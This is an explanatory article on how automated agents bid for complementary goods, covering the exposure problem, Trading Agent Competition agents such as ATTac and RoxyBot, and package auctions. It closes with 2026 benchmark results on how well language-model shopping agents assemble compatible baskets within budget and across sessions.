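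The size of that drop suggests that GPT-4o adjusted its bids to the closing rule. But a bidder who raises its maximum a little each day until the end would also count as late on this measure, so the 63% probably includes some ordinary step-by-step bidding. Bids in the simulation also always arrived, which removed the main reason to bid early. The test used only GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for newer models. GPT-5-mini, for example, might enter its full value in the first period, which would cost more than bidding late against a rival like Ben.

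## How should an agent bid for items that are useful only together?

Ana wants a flash as well as a camera. Different sellers are auctioning the two, and the flash auction closes first, so her agent has to bid on the flash before the camera's price is set. The pair is worth $200 to her, the camera alone $120, and the flash alone nothing. Judging by past sales, the camera will cost either $90 or $180, with equal probability.

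If the agent wins the flash and the camera then costs too much, Ana has paid for something she can't use. Economists call the risk of paying for part of a set and then failing to get the rest at an acceptable price the exposure problem. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (2012) points out that substitutes carry a similar risk. Ana ran into it when she bid on two cameras at once and won both.

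### What to bid for the flash

The flash adds $80, the obvious bid, only if Ana would buy the camera with or without it. In that case, the flash raises the value of what she owns from $120 to $200. If the camera costs $180, she would buy it only if she had the flash, and she would gain only $20. The table shows her surplus in each case, leaving out whatever she paid for the flash.

| | Camera costs $90 | Camera costs $180 | Average |
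|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has the flash | $110 | $20 | $65 |
| Ana has no flash | $30 | $0 (she doesn't buy) | $15 |
| Difference | $80 | $20 | $50 |

The flash therefore has a marginal value of $50, so the agent should bid $50. In a second-price auction, that bid wins the flash at any price below $50 and loses at any price above it. If the agent instead bids $80 and wins the flash for $70, Ana's expected result falls from a $15 gain without the flash to a $5 loss with it.

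*Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (Stone, Schapire and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2003) derives the general rule. The agent bids its expected surplus if it already holds the item minus its expected surplus if it can't get the item. The paper also uses the example of a camera and a flash. Of the two price forecasts, only the camera's affects the bid for the flash.

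An agent might simplify by planning on the camera's average price, $135. At that price it would buy the camera only if it already had the flash, for a surplus of $65, so it would bid $65 for the flash. This is $15 too much, because the camera might sell for $90, and at that price it would be worth buying even without the flash.

The same shortcut can also make an agent bid too little. *Bidding under Uncertainty*, which appeared in 2004 (Greenwald and Boyan, 2012), describes a buyer who values a camera and flash at $750 together but has no use for either alone. The flash costs $50, the camera costs $500 or $1,000 with equal chance, and both auctions happen at once. An agent that plans on the average camera price of $750 bids nothing, because the pair would cost $800. But an agent that bids $500 for the camera and $50 for the flash gains $200 if the camera costs $500 and loses $50 if it costs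 $1,000, for an average gain of $75.

Now suppose Ana's agent wins the flash for $50 with a bid of $50, and then finds that the camera costs $180. She can't get the $50 back, and the flash is useless alone, so the agent should spend $180 more to complete a pair worth $200. Each step was sound, but Ana has paid $230 in total and is $30 down. Without the camera, she would have been $50 down. If the camera had cost $90, she would have been $60 up.

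A hard spending limit can make this worse. If Ana had told the agent to spend no more than $200 in total, it would have had to stop after buying the flash, and she would have lost $50. An agent with such a limit should bid only $40 for the flash, because it can complete the pair only if the camera is cheap.

### Making the exposure smaller

If Ana can return the flash for a full refund, the right bid rises from $50 to $80, the obvious answer from before. The $30 difference is therefore entirely due to the risk of being stuck with the flash. If returning it costs her $8 in postage, the right bid is $72.

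The order of the purchases matters too. Suppose a shop always has the flash in stock for $50. An agent that buys the flash first leaves Ana with an average surplus of $15. An agent that starts with the camera buys both items if the camera costs $90 and neither if it costs $180, which raises the average surplus to $30. When every item has a shop price, the agent can add up the total before buying anything, though it still has to choose parts that fit together.

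### Auctions that close at the same time

Greenwald and Boyan prove that bidding an item's marginal value is the best policy when auctions close one after another in a known order, provided the agent's own bids don't affect prices. In such a sequence, the agent can take each result into account before it bids again. When auctions close at the same time, this policy isn't always best.

Bidding marginal values can do almost as well as the best plan. In the earlier example, where Ana wanted one camera and could bid in two simultaneous auctions, each camera had a marginal value of $84. Bidding $84 in both auctions would give her an average surplus of $44.35, which is 65 cents less than under the best plan.

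Bidding the marginal value of each item can lead to a large loss. Greenwald and Boyan imagine several identical items at a fixed price of $1, of which the buyer needs only one, worth $2. Since another copy is always available for $1, each copy has a marginal value of $1. An agent that bids $1 on each of eight copies wins them all and loses $6, when it could have bought one and gained $1. Each bid looks reasonable if the agent assumes it can adjust its other bids after seeing the result, but in simultaneous auctions it must place them all before seeing any results.

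To find the best set of bids, the agent has to consider every combination of wins and losses, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra item. Economic theory offers limited help. *Simultaneous Auctions for Complementary Goods* (Shin, 2013) proves that two bidders in two first-price auctions have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither bidder can gain by changing only their own. But an agent can't work out what to bid just from knowing that an equilibrium exists.

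### The travel game

Most of the practical methods came from the Trading Agent Competition, which Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan and Peter Wurman of North Carolina State University launched in 2000. Each agent acted as a travel agent for eight clients who wanted to visit Boston during the same five-day period. Eight agents competed in each 15-minute game, with 28 auctions running at once.

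Stone and Greenwald (2000), in *The First International Trading Agent Competition*, set out the rules for the three kinds of goods.

| | Supply | Price | Changing one's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Unlimited, with one market for each direction and day | A posted price between $150 and $600, which moves at random by up to $10 every 30 to 40 seconds | No resale |
| Hotel rooms | 16 rooms a night in each of two hotels, for four nights | The 16 highest bids win, and every winner pays the 16th-highest bid | No withdrawal of bids, no resale |
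| Entertainment tickets | Each agent starts with a random handful | Agents trade with each other continuously, as on a stock exchange | Agents may withdraw bids and resell tickets |

If the 15 highest bids for a room type are $300 and the next is $150, all 16 winners pay $150. Most hotel auctions closed only at the end of the game, so agents tended to hold back their serious bids until the last moments.

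Each client had an ideal arrival day and departure day, a value between $50 and $150 for staying in the better hotel, and a value between $0 and $200 for each of three kinds of entertainment. A complete trip was worth

$1,000 − $100 × (days away from the ideal dates) + hotel bonus + value of the tickets.

A trip was worth nothing unless it included a flight in, a flight out, and a room in the same hotel every night. An agent's score was the total value of its clients' trips minus what it spent.

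In one game, for example, a client of the agent ATTac wanted to stay from day 1 to day 3 and valued the better hotel at $125 and a baseball game at $113. ATTac bought one night in the better hotel and a baseball ticket. The client left a day earlier than preferred, so the trip was worth 1,000 − 100 + 125 + 113 = $1,138. All eight trips were worth a total of $9,443. ATTac spent $5,364 and earned $75 by selling tickets, so it scored 4,154.

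Agents in the game face Ana's problem on a larger scale, because a client's two flights are useless without a hotel room, just as a flash is useless without a camera. Once an agent has paid for the flights, the last missing room is worth the full value of the trip, often more than $1,000. In the preliminary rounds, the few agents that bid this much usually beat the others, because they always got their rooms and paid far less than they bid. By the finals, most teams had copied them. With more than 16 high bids for the same rooms, prices rose sharply and many scores were negative.

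Marginal-value bidding had seemed safe because it assumes the agent can't influence prices. That assumption is reasonable for one agent among many that bid differently, but it fails if many agents use the same rule and want the same rooms.

### RoxyBot and ATTac-2000

RoxyBot, which Amy Greenwald and Justin Boyan entered in 2000, divided the work into two problems, completion and allocation. Completion is deciding what else to buy or sell, given current prices and the goods the agent already holds. Allocation is deciding which client gets which goods at the end.

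Greenwald and Boyan explain in *Bidding Algorithms for Simultaneous Auctions* that RoxyBot found the best allocation exactly but used a faster, approximate search for completion so that it could update its bids more often. For each kind of good, it kept a "priceline", a list of what each unit would cost. If it already held four rooms and the next two would cost $25 and $40, the list would read 0, 0, 0, 0, 25, 40.

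RoxyBot assumed that every price would equal its forecast average and worked out the best set of goods to buy. It then bid only on the items in that set, offering the marginal value of each. Sticking to a target set keeps an agent from buying eight copies of an item when it needs only one. But because RoxyBot planned on average prices, it could still make the $65 error in Ana's example.

An agent that allocates goods to its clients one by one can miss the most valuable allocation. Stone and Greenwald give the example of one symphony ticket and one theatre ticket for two clients on the same night. Client A values the symphony at $90 and the theatre at $80, while client B values them at $175 and $150. If the agent serves A first, A gets the symphony ticket and B gets the theatre ticket, for a total value of $240. Swapping the tickets raises the total to $255.

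But such mistakes had a limited effect on the final ranking. RoxyBot and ATTac found the best allocation in all 13 of their games on competition day. T1, which finished last among the eight finalists, still achieved 98.8% of the best possible value, so most of its deficit must have come from what it bought and how much it paid.

The winner, ATTac-2000, repeatedly calculated the most profitable set of trips at current prices, usually in under a second (Stone, Littman et al., *ATTac-2000*). For most of the game it made only low bids on hotel rooms, so that it could still change its plans. Waiting to buy flights cost nothing on average, because their prices were as likely to fall as to rise. Near the end, it bought the flights and bid for the rooms together.

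For each room a client needed, the bidding agent ATTac bid the full amount it would lose if the trip fell through. On a two-night trip, it might bid over $1,000 on each of two rooms and pay more for them than the trip was worth. Splitting the amount between the rooms would have removed that risk, but the lower bids would have made ATTac more likely to lose a room, and losing either one would have ruined the trip.

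Timing also created exposure. In the preliminary rounds, ATTac switched to final bidding 50 seconds before the end. When the network was slow, it sometimes bought the flights but its hotel bids arrived too late. Seven of its 88 preliminary scores were below zero. The team then changed ATTac to measure the network delay in each game and start final bidding earlier when necessary.

ATTac's other main improvement was to learn from earlier games which hotels became expensive. If a room's current price was below its predicted closing price, the agent used the prediction to plan. In the last two games, when some hotels closed above $400, ATTac avoided those hotels better than its closest rivals did.

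On competition day, ATTac averaged 3,398 points over 13 games, ahead of RoxyBot with 3,283, Aster with 3,068 and UmbcTAC with 3,051. T1 averaged 1,167. Stone and Greenwald call the top four a statistical tie, so the ranking is weak evidence that ATTac's design was better than RoxyBot's.

Controlled games give clearer evidence for price prediction. Stone and colleagues ran ATTac against two kinds of altered copies, both of which planned using current prices instead of predicted ones. "High-bidders" made the same large hotel bids as ATTac, while "low-bidders" offered only $50 above the current price. Against seven high-bidders, ATTac scored on average 9,526 points more than they did, mostly because they kept buying very expensive rooms. When it played two high-bidders and five low-bidders, prices stayed stable and ATTac beat the high-bidders by only 209 points, which may have been due to chance.

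Price prediction therefore helped greatly when prices soared and did little harm when they didn't. But the researchers expected that eight copies of ATTac would all choose the same rooms, expecting them to be cheap, and lose a lot of money. A shopping agent with millions of users could have the same problem.

### Forecasting a range of prices

In 2001 the organisers changed the rules so that flight prices tended to rise and, from the fourth minute on, one randomly chosen hotel auction closed each minute. Waiting to buy flights therefore usually meant paying more. An agent could no longer leave every decision to the end, but it could learn from each hotel auction that closed.

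ATTac-2001 bid for hotel rooms using the calculation behind Ana's $50 bid. For each type of room, it assumed that the auction for that type would close next and took these steps.

1. It drew a possible closing price for every other open auction from its forecast.
2. It worked out the most profitable purchases at those prices, first assuming it had the room and then assuming it couldn't get it.
3. It noted the difference in surplus.
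4. It repeated this with new prices for as long as time allowed, and bid the average difference.

The forecasts came from a machine-learning program that the team had trained on past games. Its inputs included the minutes remaining, current room and flight prices, the closing prices of finished auctions and, in the later rounds, which rival agents were playing. For each of 50 amounts, the program estimated the chance that a room's price would rise by at least that much. ATTac could therefore consider a range of possible prices instead of only their average, just as a camera buyer might plan for both $90 and $180 instead of $135.

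ATTac-2001 had the best score in the 2001 competition by one measure and came second by another. The official winner, livingagents, was much simpler in that it decided on its bids at the start and didn't keep revising them as most other agents did. Good initial forecasts can apparently make up for a lack of later adjustment, at least in a game with familiar rules.

Greenwald and Boyan later tested several bidding rules in games between teams of four agents. A 2002 version of RoxyBot drew 50 sets of possible prices, made a plan for each and chose the plan with the best average result across all the sets. It beat the 2000 version by 2,031 points to 1,837 over 50 games, which supports planning with a range of prices. The 2000 version scored higher than a simpler agent that bid the marginal value of every item, calculated at average prices. The scores were 1,612 to 1,508 over 75 games, a gap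 that could easily be chance.

The rule from ATTac-2001 lost to the 2002 RoxyBot in these tests, by 1,920 to 915 over 25 games. It averages marginal values and bids on every item, so it can win several rooms when it needs one. Greenwald and Boyan conclude that because agents couldn't withdraw their bids, the hotel auctions were more like simultaneous auctions than sequential ones, even though they closed at different times. The tests didn't use ATTac's own price forecasts, so they compare the bidding rules, not the complete agents.

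### RoxyBot-06

RoxyBot won the 2006 competition with a different forecasting method and a better way of choosing bids. *RoxyBot-06* (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014) describes both.

To forecast hotel prices, the agent simulated the market. It knew its own eight clients and made up 56 random clients for its seven rivals. Starting from low prices, the simulation worked out which trip each client would choose, raised the price of any room that more than 16 clients wanted, and repeated these steps until there were no such rooms. The final prices formed one scenario, and the agent generated more scenarios by running the simulation again with new random clients. The method requires knowing what kinds of clients exist, but it doesn't require records of past hotel prices.

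RoxyBot then searched for the single set of bids with the best average result across the scenarios. Because this technique, called sample average approximation, evaluates the bids together, it can reject a plan that buys two alternative rooms in the same scenario. Marginal-value bidding may not avoid that mistake. With enough scenarios, the technique almost certainly finds the best bids for the forecast, but the forecast may be wrong.

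With few scenarios the method has a blind spot. It never bids more than the highest price in its samples, because that price is enough to win in every case it knows about. If the forecast is accurate and there are S scenarios, the real price is higher than all of them with probability

1/(S + 1).

With 49 scenarios, the agent has a 2% chance of failing to get a given room, even if the room is worth far more than its price. If it needs eight different rooms with independent prices, the chance of getting them all is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so it would miss at least one room in about one case out of seven. To address this, the team added scenarios in which each room in turn reached its highest possible price.

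Greenwald and colleagues compared eight bidding methods in controlled games, using agents that all forecast prices the same way. They removed flights and entertainment from the game and made all hotel auctions close after one round. Over 1,000 games, two versions of sample average approximation scored highest when the agents' own bids set the prices, and were among the best when a simulation set them. This is good evidence for sample average approximation in simultaneous auctions, which the researchers designed it for.

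The competition result was much closer. RoxyBot beat the University of Michigan's Walverine by 0.22 points, with both averaging about 4,032 over 165 games. WhiteDolphin came third with 3,936. RoxyBot had been third after the first day, when an error gave it single price estimates for entertainment tickets instead of a range. The team fixed the error and also let the agent bid on flights twice a minute instead of once. They credit the win to the flight change.

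Figures from the last day show how much exposure the agents accepted. They are averages per game, with 80 games for each agent.

| Agent | Rooms bought | Rooms unused | Spent on hotels | Spent on flights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoxyBot | 16.0 | 2.2 | $1,102 | $4,615 | 4,179 |
| Walverine | 16.8 | 1.8 | $1,065 | $4,655 | 4,154 |
| WhiteDolphin | 23.2 | 9.5 | $882 | $4,592 | 4,130 |
| kin_agent | 15.1 | 0.0 | $1,185 | $4,867 | 3,862 |

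WhiteDolphin left two rooms in five unused but scored only 49 points less than RoxyBot, because it bought its rooms cheaply. Kin_agent wasted no rooms and gave its clients the most valuable trips of any finalist, but it spent the most and finished well behind. An agent that never buys a useless item may be paying too much to be sure that everything it buys gets used, so the number of unused purchases is a poor measure of how well it bids.

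Any of these agents' forecasts could be wrong once rivals used the same method. One response is to look for "self-confirming" forecasts, which are correct when every agent bases its bids on them. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (2012) proves that using such forecasts is not always optimal, but reports that it did well in experiments against other known methods.

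### One bid for the whole set

An auction can also remove the exposure problem by accepting package bids, each of which covers a set of items and wins all of them or none. Economists call this a combinatorial auction. Ana could bid $200 for the pair and $120 for the camera alone, on the condition that at most one of her bids wins. If rivals outbid her, she gets nothing and pays nothing. She can never end up with only the flash. Stone and colleagues note that such an auction would have let ATTac make one bid for all the rooms in a trip.

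Package bids in a combinatorial auction avoid the exposure problem, even for goods that sellers won't take back, such as flights or radio licences. *On Framework and Hybrid Auction Approach to the Spectrum Licensing Procedure* (2009) claims that only a combinatorial auction does this, which is too strong because a free right of return would also protect Ana.

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom described a combinatorial auction in which proxies do the bidding, much as they do on eBay.

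1. Each bidder tells a proxy what every package they want is worth to them.
2. In each round, the auctioneer finds the combination of bids that brings in the most money without selling any item twice or accepting two bids from the same person.
3. Each proxy whose bidder is not currently winning raises its bid by one increment on the package that would leave the most surplus.
4. The auction ends when no losing proxy can raise a bid without exceeding its bidder's value. The winners pay what their proxies bid.

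Suppose Ana now wants the pair or nothing and values it at $200. Ben wants only the camera and would pay $130, and Eva wants only the flash and would pay $90. Together, Ben and Eva value the goods at $220, so they should win. Their proxies' bids rise together until Eva's reaches $90, and then Ben's rises alone to about $110, where the two bids together match Ana's $200. Ana gets neither item and owes nothing. In separate auctions, she might have bought the flash first and then lost the camera to Ben.

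But package bids give bidders a new reason to understate their values. If Eva claims that the flash is worth only $75 to her, Ben's proxy has to go up to about $125, and she saves $15 at his expense. If Ben also understates his value and claims $115, their bids total only $190. Ana then wins, and Eva and Ben both lose goods they would have been willing to pay for. Unlike in Vickrey's auction, stating one's true value is no longer a dominant strategy. Ausubel and Milgrom showed that honest bidding is an equilibrium if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, but package bids are less necessary in that case.

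The computer scientists David Parkes and Lyle Ungar addressed this problem in 2000 with proxies for iBundle, a combinatorial auction that runs in rounds. Each proxy always bids on the package that is best at current prices, given the values its user has stated, so the user can't manipulate the bidding from round to round. At the end, the auction moves prices towards those of a Vickrey auction, so users gain less by misstating their values.

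Choosing the winning combination can also be slow. No known method is fast in every case, and the auctioneer may have to solve the problem again in each round. The computation can still be manageable for a few dozen goods. ATTac-2000 solved a similar problem 1,866 times in 32 practice games and took a second or less in 93% of cases, though the three slowest took over a minute each.

Someone also has to run the auction for all the goods in the set. Ana's camera and flash come from different sellers, and eBay takes bids on each listing separately. A travel site or a large shop might accept one bid for several of its own products, but it has no obvious reason to include a competitor's.

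For an ordinary user, the biggest difficulty may be the number of questions to answer. With n items there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible packages, so the user must value three packages for two items and 1,023 for ten. The travel game avoided this because a formula and six numbers per client gave the value of every possible trip. Stone, Schapire and colleagues acknowledge that real clients would not have such a formula, and that an agent would need to draw out their preferences.

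An auction in rounds can reduce the number of questions a proxy has to ask, because the proxy only needs to learn which package is best at current prices. If the camera stands at $90 and the flash at $40, Ana's proxy can ask whether the pair is worth more than $130 to her and whether the flash would add more than $40 to the camera. If she says yes to both, it can bid on the pair. It doesn't need to learn that the flash would add exactly $80 unless the flash's price gets close to that. Researchers have begun to test language models as proxies that ask such questions in ordinary words.

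## How well do current agents assemble baskets that fit?

Ana's agent does not face the exposure problem when shop prices are fixed. It still has to choose one item for each role so that the parts work together, the shop accepts the order, and the total after delivery and coupons stays within the budget.

Choosing the items one at a time often fails, because each choice limits the next. Suppose a shop's best-rated camera costs $150 and the only flash that fits it costs $70. The second-best camera costs $120, and its flash costs $60. An agent that starts with the best camera has $50 of Ana's $200 left, too little for the flash. An agent that compares whole pairs finds the second camera and its flash for $180.

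### Furniture for $1,000

*Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent that failed to assemble a full basket within budget. A browser agent uses web pages as a person would, by clicking and typing. The user wanted a bed frame, mattress, desk, chair, floor lamp, air purifier and carpet for no more than $1,000 in total. The agent had to find three candidates for each, then pick the combination with the best overall rating. It chose items one after another until it went over budget, then stopped. This left some categories empty, although cheaper candidates would have kept the full set within $1,000.

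With three candidates in each of seven categories, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets, which a computer can check almost instantly. Another agent in the same paper wrote a short program that totaled the prices and the ratings in every set and kept the best one within budget. It got the prices and ratings from functions the researchers had prepared for each website, so it didn't have to keep track of them over a long series of clicks.

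This is a single comparison in a paper that argues for giving agents such functions, so it is evidence of how a browser agent can fail but not of how often. The program could fail too, because it looks only at prices and ratings and might pair a queen-size mattress with a twin bed frame.

### How JD.com tested whole baskets

*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents get everything right at once. A user might want a phone with accessories that fit it, or a meal for four with enough dishes and drinks. The researchers, who work for the Chinese retailer JD.com, used a frozen catalogue of 4.3 million ordinary products and 341,000 items from takeout and quick-delivery shops. Of the 291 tasks, 151 involve only ordinary products, 90 only takeout or quick delivery, and 50 both.

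The researchers built each task backwards from a solution.

1. A language model, GPT-5.5, searched the catalogue for a basket that suited a theme, and a program checked that the shops would accept the order.
2. GPT-5.5 designed five or six coupons for that basket, including tempting ones that weren't the best choice. A program then found the cheapest valid combination.
3. A program set a budget around the resulting bill.
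4. GPT-5.5 wrote the shopper's request and a list of requirements, about 11 per task, for judging the answers.

The hidden basket guarantees that every task has a solution, but an agent can pass with any other basket that meets the request. Of 1,729 successful answers, only 7.2% matched the hidden basket exactly, and 33.1% had no product in common with it.

The final bill is the price of the goods, minus the coupon discounts, plus delivery. Suppose the goods cost 150 yuan, one coupon takes 20 yuan off orders of at least 120 yuan, another takes 10% off, and delivery costs 5 yuan. Fixed discounts apply first, so the first coupon lowers the price to 130 yuan, the second lowers it to 117, and delivery brings the bill to 122. An agent that applied the 10% discount first would calculate a bill of 120 yuan.

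Spending thresholds can make a larger basket cheaper. With the 20-yuan coupon alone, goods worth 115 yuan cost the full 115, but adding a 6-yuan item brings the total down to 101. Takeout shops also set minimum orders and free-delivery thresholds. An agent therefore can't tell whether a basket fits the budget just by adding up the listed prices.

### Good parts, modest whole

Each answer had to pass four checks. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, the best agent, with and without extended reasoning before it acts.

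| Check | What the agent needs to pass | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable basket | Every requirement in the request, including that the parts fit together | 83.8% | 64.9% |
| Coupons and budget | The cheapest valid coupons for its basket, and a final bill within the budget | 83.8% | 28.5% |
| Presentation | A clear summary, reasons for the choices, readable costs and two similar criteria | 92.4% | 93.1% |
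| Reported figures | Every price, discount and total, stated and correct | 90.4% | 70.8% |
| All four | | 61.2% | 14.4% |

A program ran the coupon and budget check. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the other checks. For the last one, it used figures that a program had recalculated.

GPT-5.5 with reasoning passed each check at least 83.8% of the time, yet it failed nearly four tasks in ten. If failures on the four checks were independent, the chance of passing them all would be

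0.838 × 0.838 × 0.924 × 0.904 ≈ 0.59.

The actual figure of 61.2% is slightly higher, so the failures overlapped a little.

The same thing happens within the first check. Across all the agents, the chance of missing any single requirement was only about 5% to 7%. But an agent with a 5% chance of missing each requirement, independently of the others, would meet all 11 in only 57% of tasks. The agents did better, averaging 67%, because their misses tended to fall in the same tasks. Even one unsuitable item can stop the other ten from working together if, for example, it is the cable that connects them.

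### Which failures cost the user something

An unsuitable basket may be useless, and a missed coupon or an overspent budget costs the user money, but a badly organised answer is only a nuisance if the order is right. The overall score treats these failures alike.

Li and colleagues don't report how often agents got both the basket and the price right, but a range can be calculated from their other figures. GPT-5.5 with reasoning failed the basket check in 16.2% of tasks and the coupon and budget check in the same share. It therefore passed both checks in between 67.6% of tasks, if the failures never overlapped, and 83.8%, if they always did. The last column of the next table gives this range for all 11 agents.

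| Agent | All four checks, with reasoning | All four, without | Basket and price both right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2% | 14.4% | 68–84% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.9% | 30.2% | 56–75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 35.7% | 53–70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.8% | 11.3% | 52–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.5% | 21.3% | 50–71% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 44.0% | 14.1% | 44–67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.4% | 4.1% | 34–64% |
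| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.8% | 23.4% | 36–66% |
| MiniMax M3 | 25.4% | 6.2% | 26–54% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 17.5% | 3.1% | 18–46% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.2% | 12.4% | 5–20% |

Agents with similar overall scores can differ greatly in what they would cost a user. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 11.3% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 14.4%, but a shopper would be better off with Opus. At least 52% of Opus's orders were sound, and it failed mostly on presentation, where it passed only 19.6% of the time. At most 28.5% of GPT-5.5's orders were sound, because it usually missed the cheapest coupons.

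Misreported figures are somewhere in between. An answer fails that check if it leaves out the subtotal for one item, which does little harm, or if it gives the wrong final bill, which matters a lot to a user who relies on that number to approve the order. The published pass rates don't separate omissions from errors. Doubao without reasoning passed only 45% of the time, so its users would have to check the total themselves.

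### Where the agents went wrong

The failure rate was highest for requirements that link several items, such as a case that must fit the phone in the basket, followed by requirements about quantity. The agents could usually find suitable single products but had more trouble making sure that the products worked together. For a gaming computer, that means matching the processor's socket, the type of memory, the power supply and the size of the case.

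The agents had trouble choosing between coupons that the user can't combine, but they rarely overlooked one that they could simply add to the others. Among answers with a valid combination, the share with the cheapest combination rose from 68% without reasoning to 83% with it. The check is pass or fail, so it doesn't measure how much the mistakes cost. Some mistakes must have cost very little, because the typical takeout task has a budget of about 32 yuan.

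When agents missed a budget, they often spent too little. A third of the tasks set an upper limit, a third gave a range, and the rest asked for a total of "around" some amount. Agents met 85% of the limits and 87% of the ranges but only 49% of the approximate targets. In 36% of the approximate tasks, they spent less than the researchers allowed. These rates imply that agents spent too little in more than two in five of all the tasks where they missed the budget.

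Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the user meant. The researchers treated "around 300 yuan" as 250 to 350, reasoning that a much cheaper basket probably contains fewer or lower-quality goods. They based the width of that range on a survey of 35 people, whose typical answer ran from 17% below the stated amount to 13% above it. But a user who gets everything they asked for at 240 yuan may be delighted. The agents seem to have treated a target as a maximum, which is safer than erring in the other direction when spending someone else's money.

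Reasoning helped 10 of the 11 agents. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with it, apparently because it did more arithmetic without the calculator. With reasoning, it used the calculator 1.2 times per task, down from 4.2, and made more arithmetic errors.

### How far the scores carry over to real shops

The frozen catalogue makes the test easier than real shopping. Prices don't change, nothing sells out, and the agents never pay or wait for a delivery. They also search through ready-made tools instead of web pages. Browsing adds more errors, especially across several shops. Jiang and colleagues cite IBM's browser agent CUGA, which completed 61.7% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, but only 35.4% of those that involved more than one site.

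Every task also has a solution, because the researchers built each task from one. Real users sometimes ask for things that don't exist at the price they want. A good agent should tell them so, but the test doesn't measure whether agents do this.

GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, since it wrote the tasks and found the hidden baskets with similar search tools. But it came only fifth among the agents without reasoning, so writing the tasks can't have helped it much there.

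The model judge, Gemini, probably scores the agents slightly too low. People checked 30 answers, all from Qwen without reasoning, and Gemini's verdicts matched theirs on 97.6% of 700 decisions, most of which were easy passes. The percentages imply that people found 13 cases where a basket failed a requirement. Gemini marked 11 of these as failures, along with six requirements that people had passed. One failed requirement fails the whole task, so even a few false alarms can noticeably lower an agent's score.

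The scores are also already dated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces a newer model that the company calls state of the art in computer use and browsing, but nobody appears to have published a ComboShoppingBench score for it. The 61.2% is best read as a result for mid-2026 models. Newer ones may well do better, given how much reasoning alone added to GPT-5.5's score.

### When one purchase limits the next

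People often buy a set over time, such as a television now, a soundbar next month and a wall mount later. The agent may start each purchase in a new session, where it has to recall what it bought before. If it chooses an early item badly, the user has to keep that item or return it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, test whether agents can choose products that fit together, using the MemoryArena benchmark. Each of its 150 shopping tasks is a chain of six purchases with an overall budget. At each step the agent chooses from five products, two of which don't fit with the other purchases. It must buy whichever of the remaining three has the best rating, the highest price or the lowest price, depending on the instructions, so only one product is right.

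Some agents could see the full record of earlier sessions. Others used a memory system, which stores notes or extracts from past sessions and looks up what seems relevant.

| Model and memory | All six purchases right | Single purchases right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, full record | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini, full record | 1% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full record | 12% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full record | 12% | 79% |
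| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full record | 13% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, nine memory systems | 0% | 27–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, four memory systems | 0–4% | 48–55% |

If all six steps in a chain were equally hard and independent, an agent that gets each purchase right 79% of the time would complete 24% of the chains (0.79⁶). The two Claude models completed about half as many. Uneven difficulty would explain at least part of the gap, because the chance of completing a chain depends heavily on its hardest steps. According to He and colleagues, success fell as the chains went on.

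Two of their examples show how the purchases went wrong. In one, the agent had spent $120.48 of a $220 budget and had to buy the cheapest suitable face cream. GPT-5-mini bought the first plausible one, at $19.99, without checking the others, including one at $13.45. In the other, the agent had to choose a wall mount for a soundbar it had bought earlier. The instructions ruled out low-profile mounts for compact soundbars, but the memory system didn't retrieve the fact that this soundbar was compact, so the agent bought a low-profile mount. With the full record, the same model chose correctly.

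Better memory alone won't solve the problem, because GPT-5-mini still failed to apply the facts it needed when it had them. When it was given the correct results of all the earlier steps and a short summary of how to proceed, its success rate rose by only 1.6 percentage points from 1%.

MemoryArena is in some ways a harsher test than ComboShoppingBench, because an agent that buys a product other than the expected one fails even if a real user would be happy with it. Some of the clashes are also matters of taste that might not bother the buyer. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an earlier purchase has the word "gold" in its description, so a wedding-themed item fits and a unicorn-themed one doesn't.

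Like He and colleagues, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* that GPT-5-mini almost never gets all six purchases right. They ran all 150 shopping tasks with four kinds of memory. The model completed one chain with the plain full record and none with the other three, which included their own company's product. Single purchases were right 24% to 30% of the time, about half the rate He and colleagues found for similar set-ups, so this measure seems to depend a lot on how researchers run or score the test.

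Other memory designs have done better across MemoryArena as a whole, which also includes travel planning, web research, mathematics and physics. Chen and colleagues' method checks each finished stage and goes back to an earlier point if it finds a mistake. It raised average success by 7.8 to 20.4 percentage points over the methods they compared it with. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) reports an average of 24%, against 20% for the next best method, and the highest shopping success of the methods tested. Going back is easy in a simulation, but a real shopper may have to return the soundbar and pay the postage.

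### What a check before payment can catch

In JD.com's test, the agents couldn't use the program that checked their coupons and budgets, but a real shopping agent could run a similar program before it pays. Six coupons allow at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the program can try them all. It can also recalculate the bill with delivery, compare it with the budget, and confirm that the order meets the shop's minimum and includes an item for every role. Checking the roles would have detected the missing furniture, which a spending cap in the payment system would not have done.

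For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, such a check could catch the 16.2% of tasks that failed on coupons or budget. Wrong coupons are easy to fix automatically, but if the basket is over budget, the agent has to find a cheaper one and may make a new mistake.

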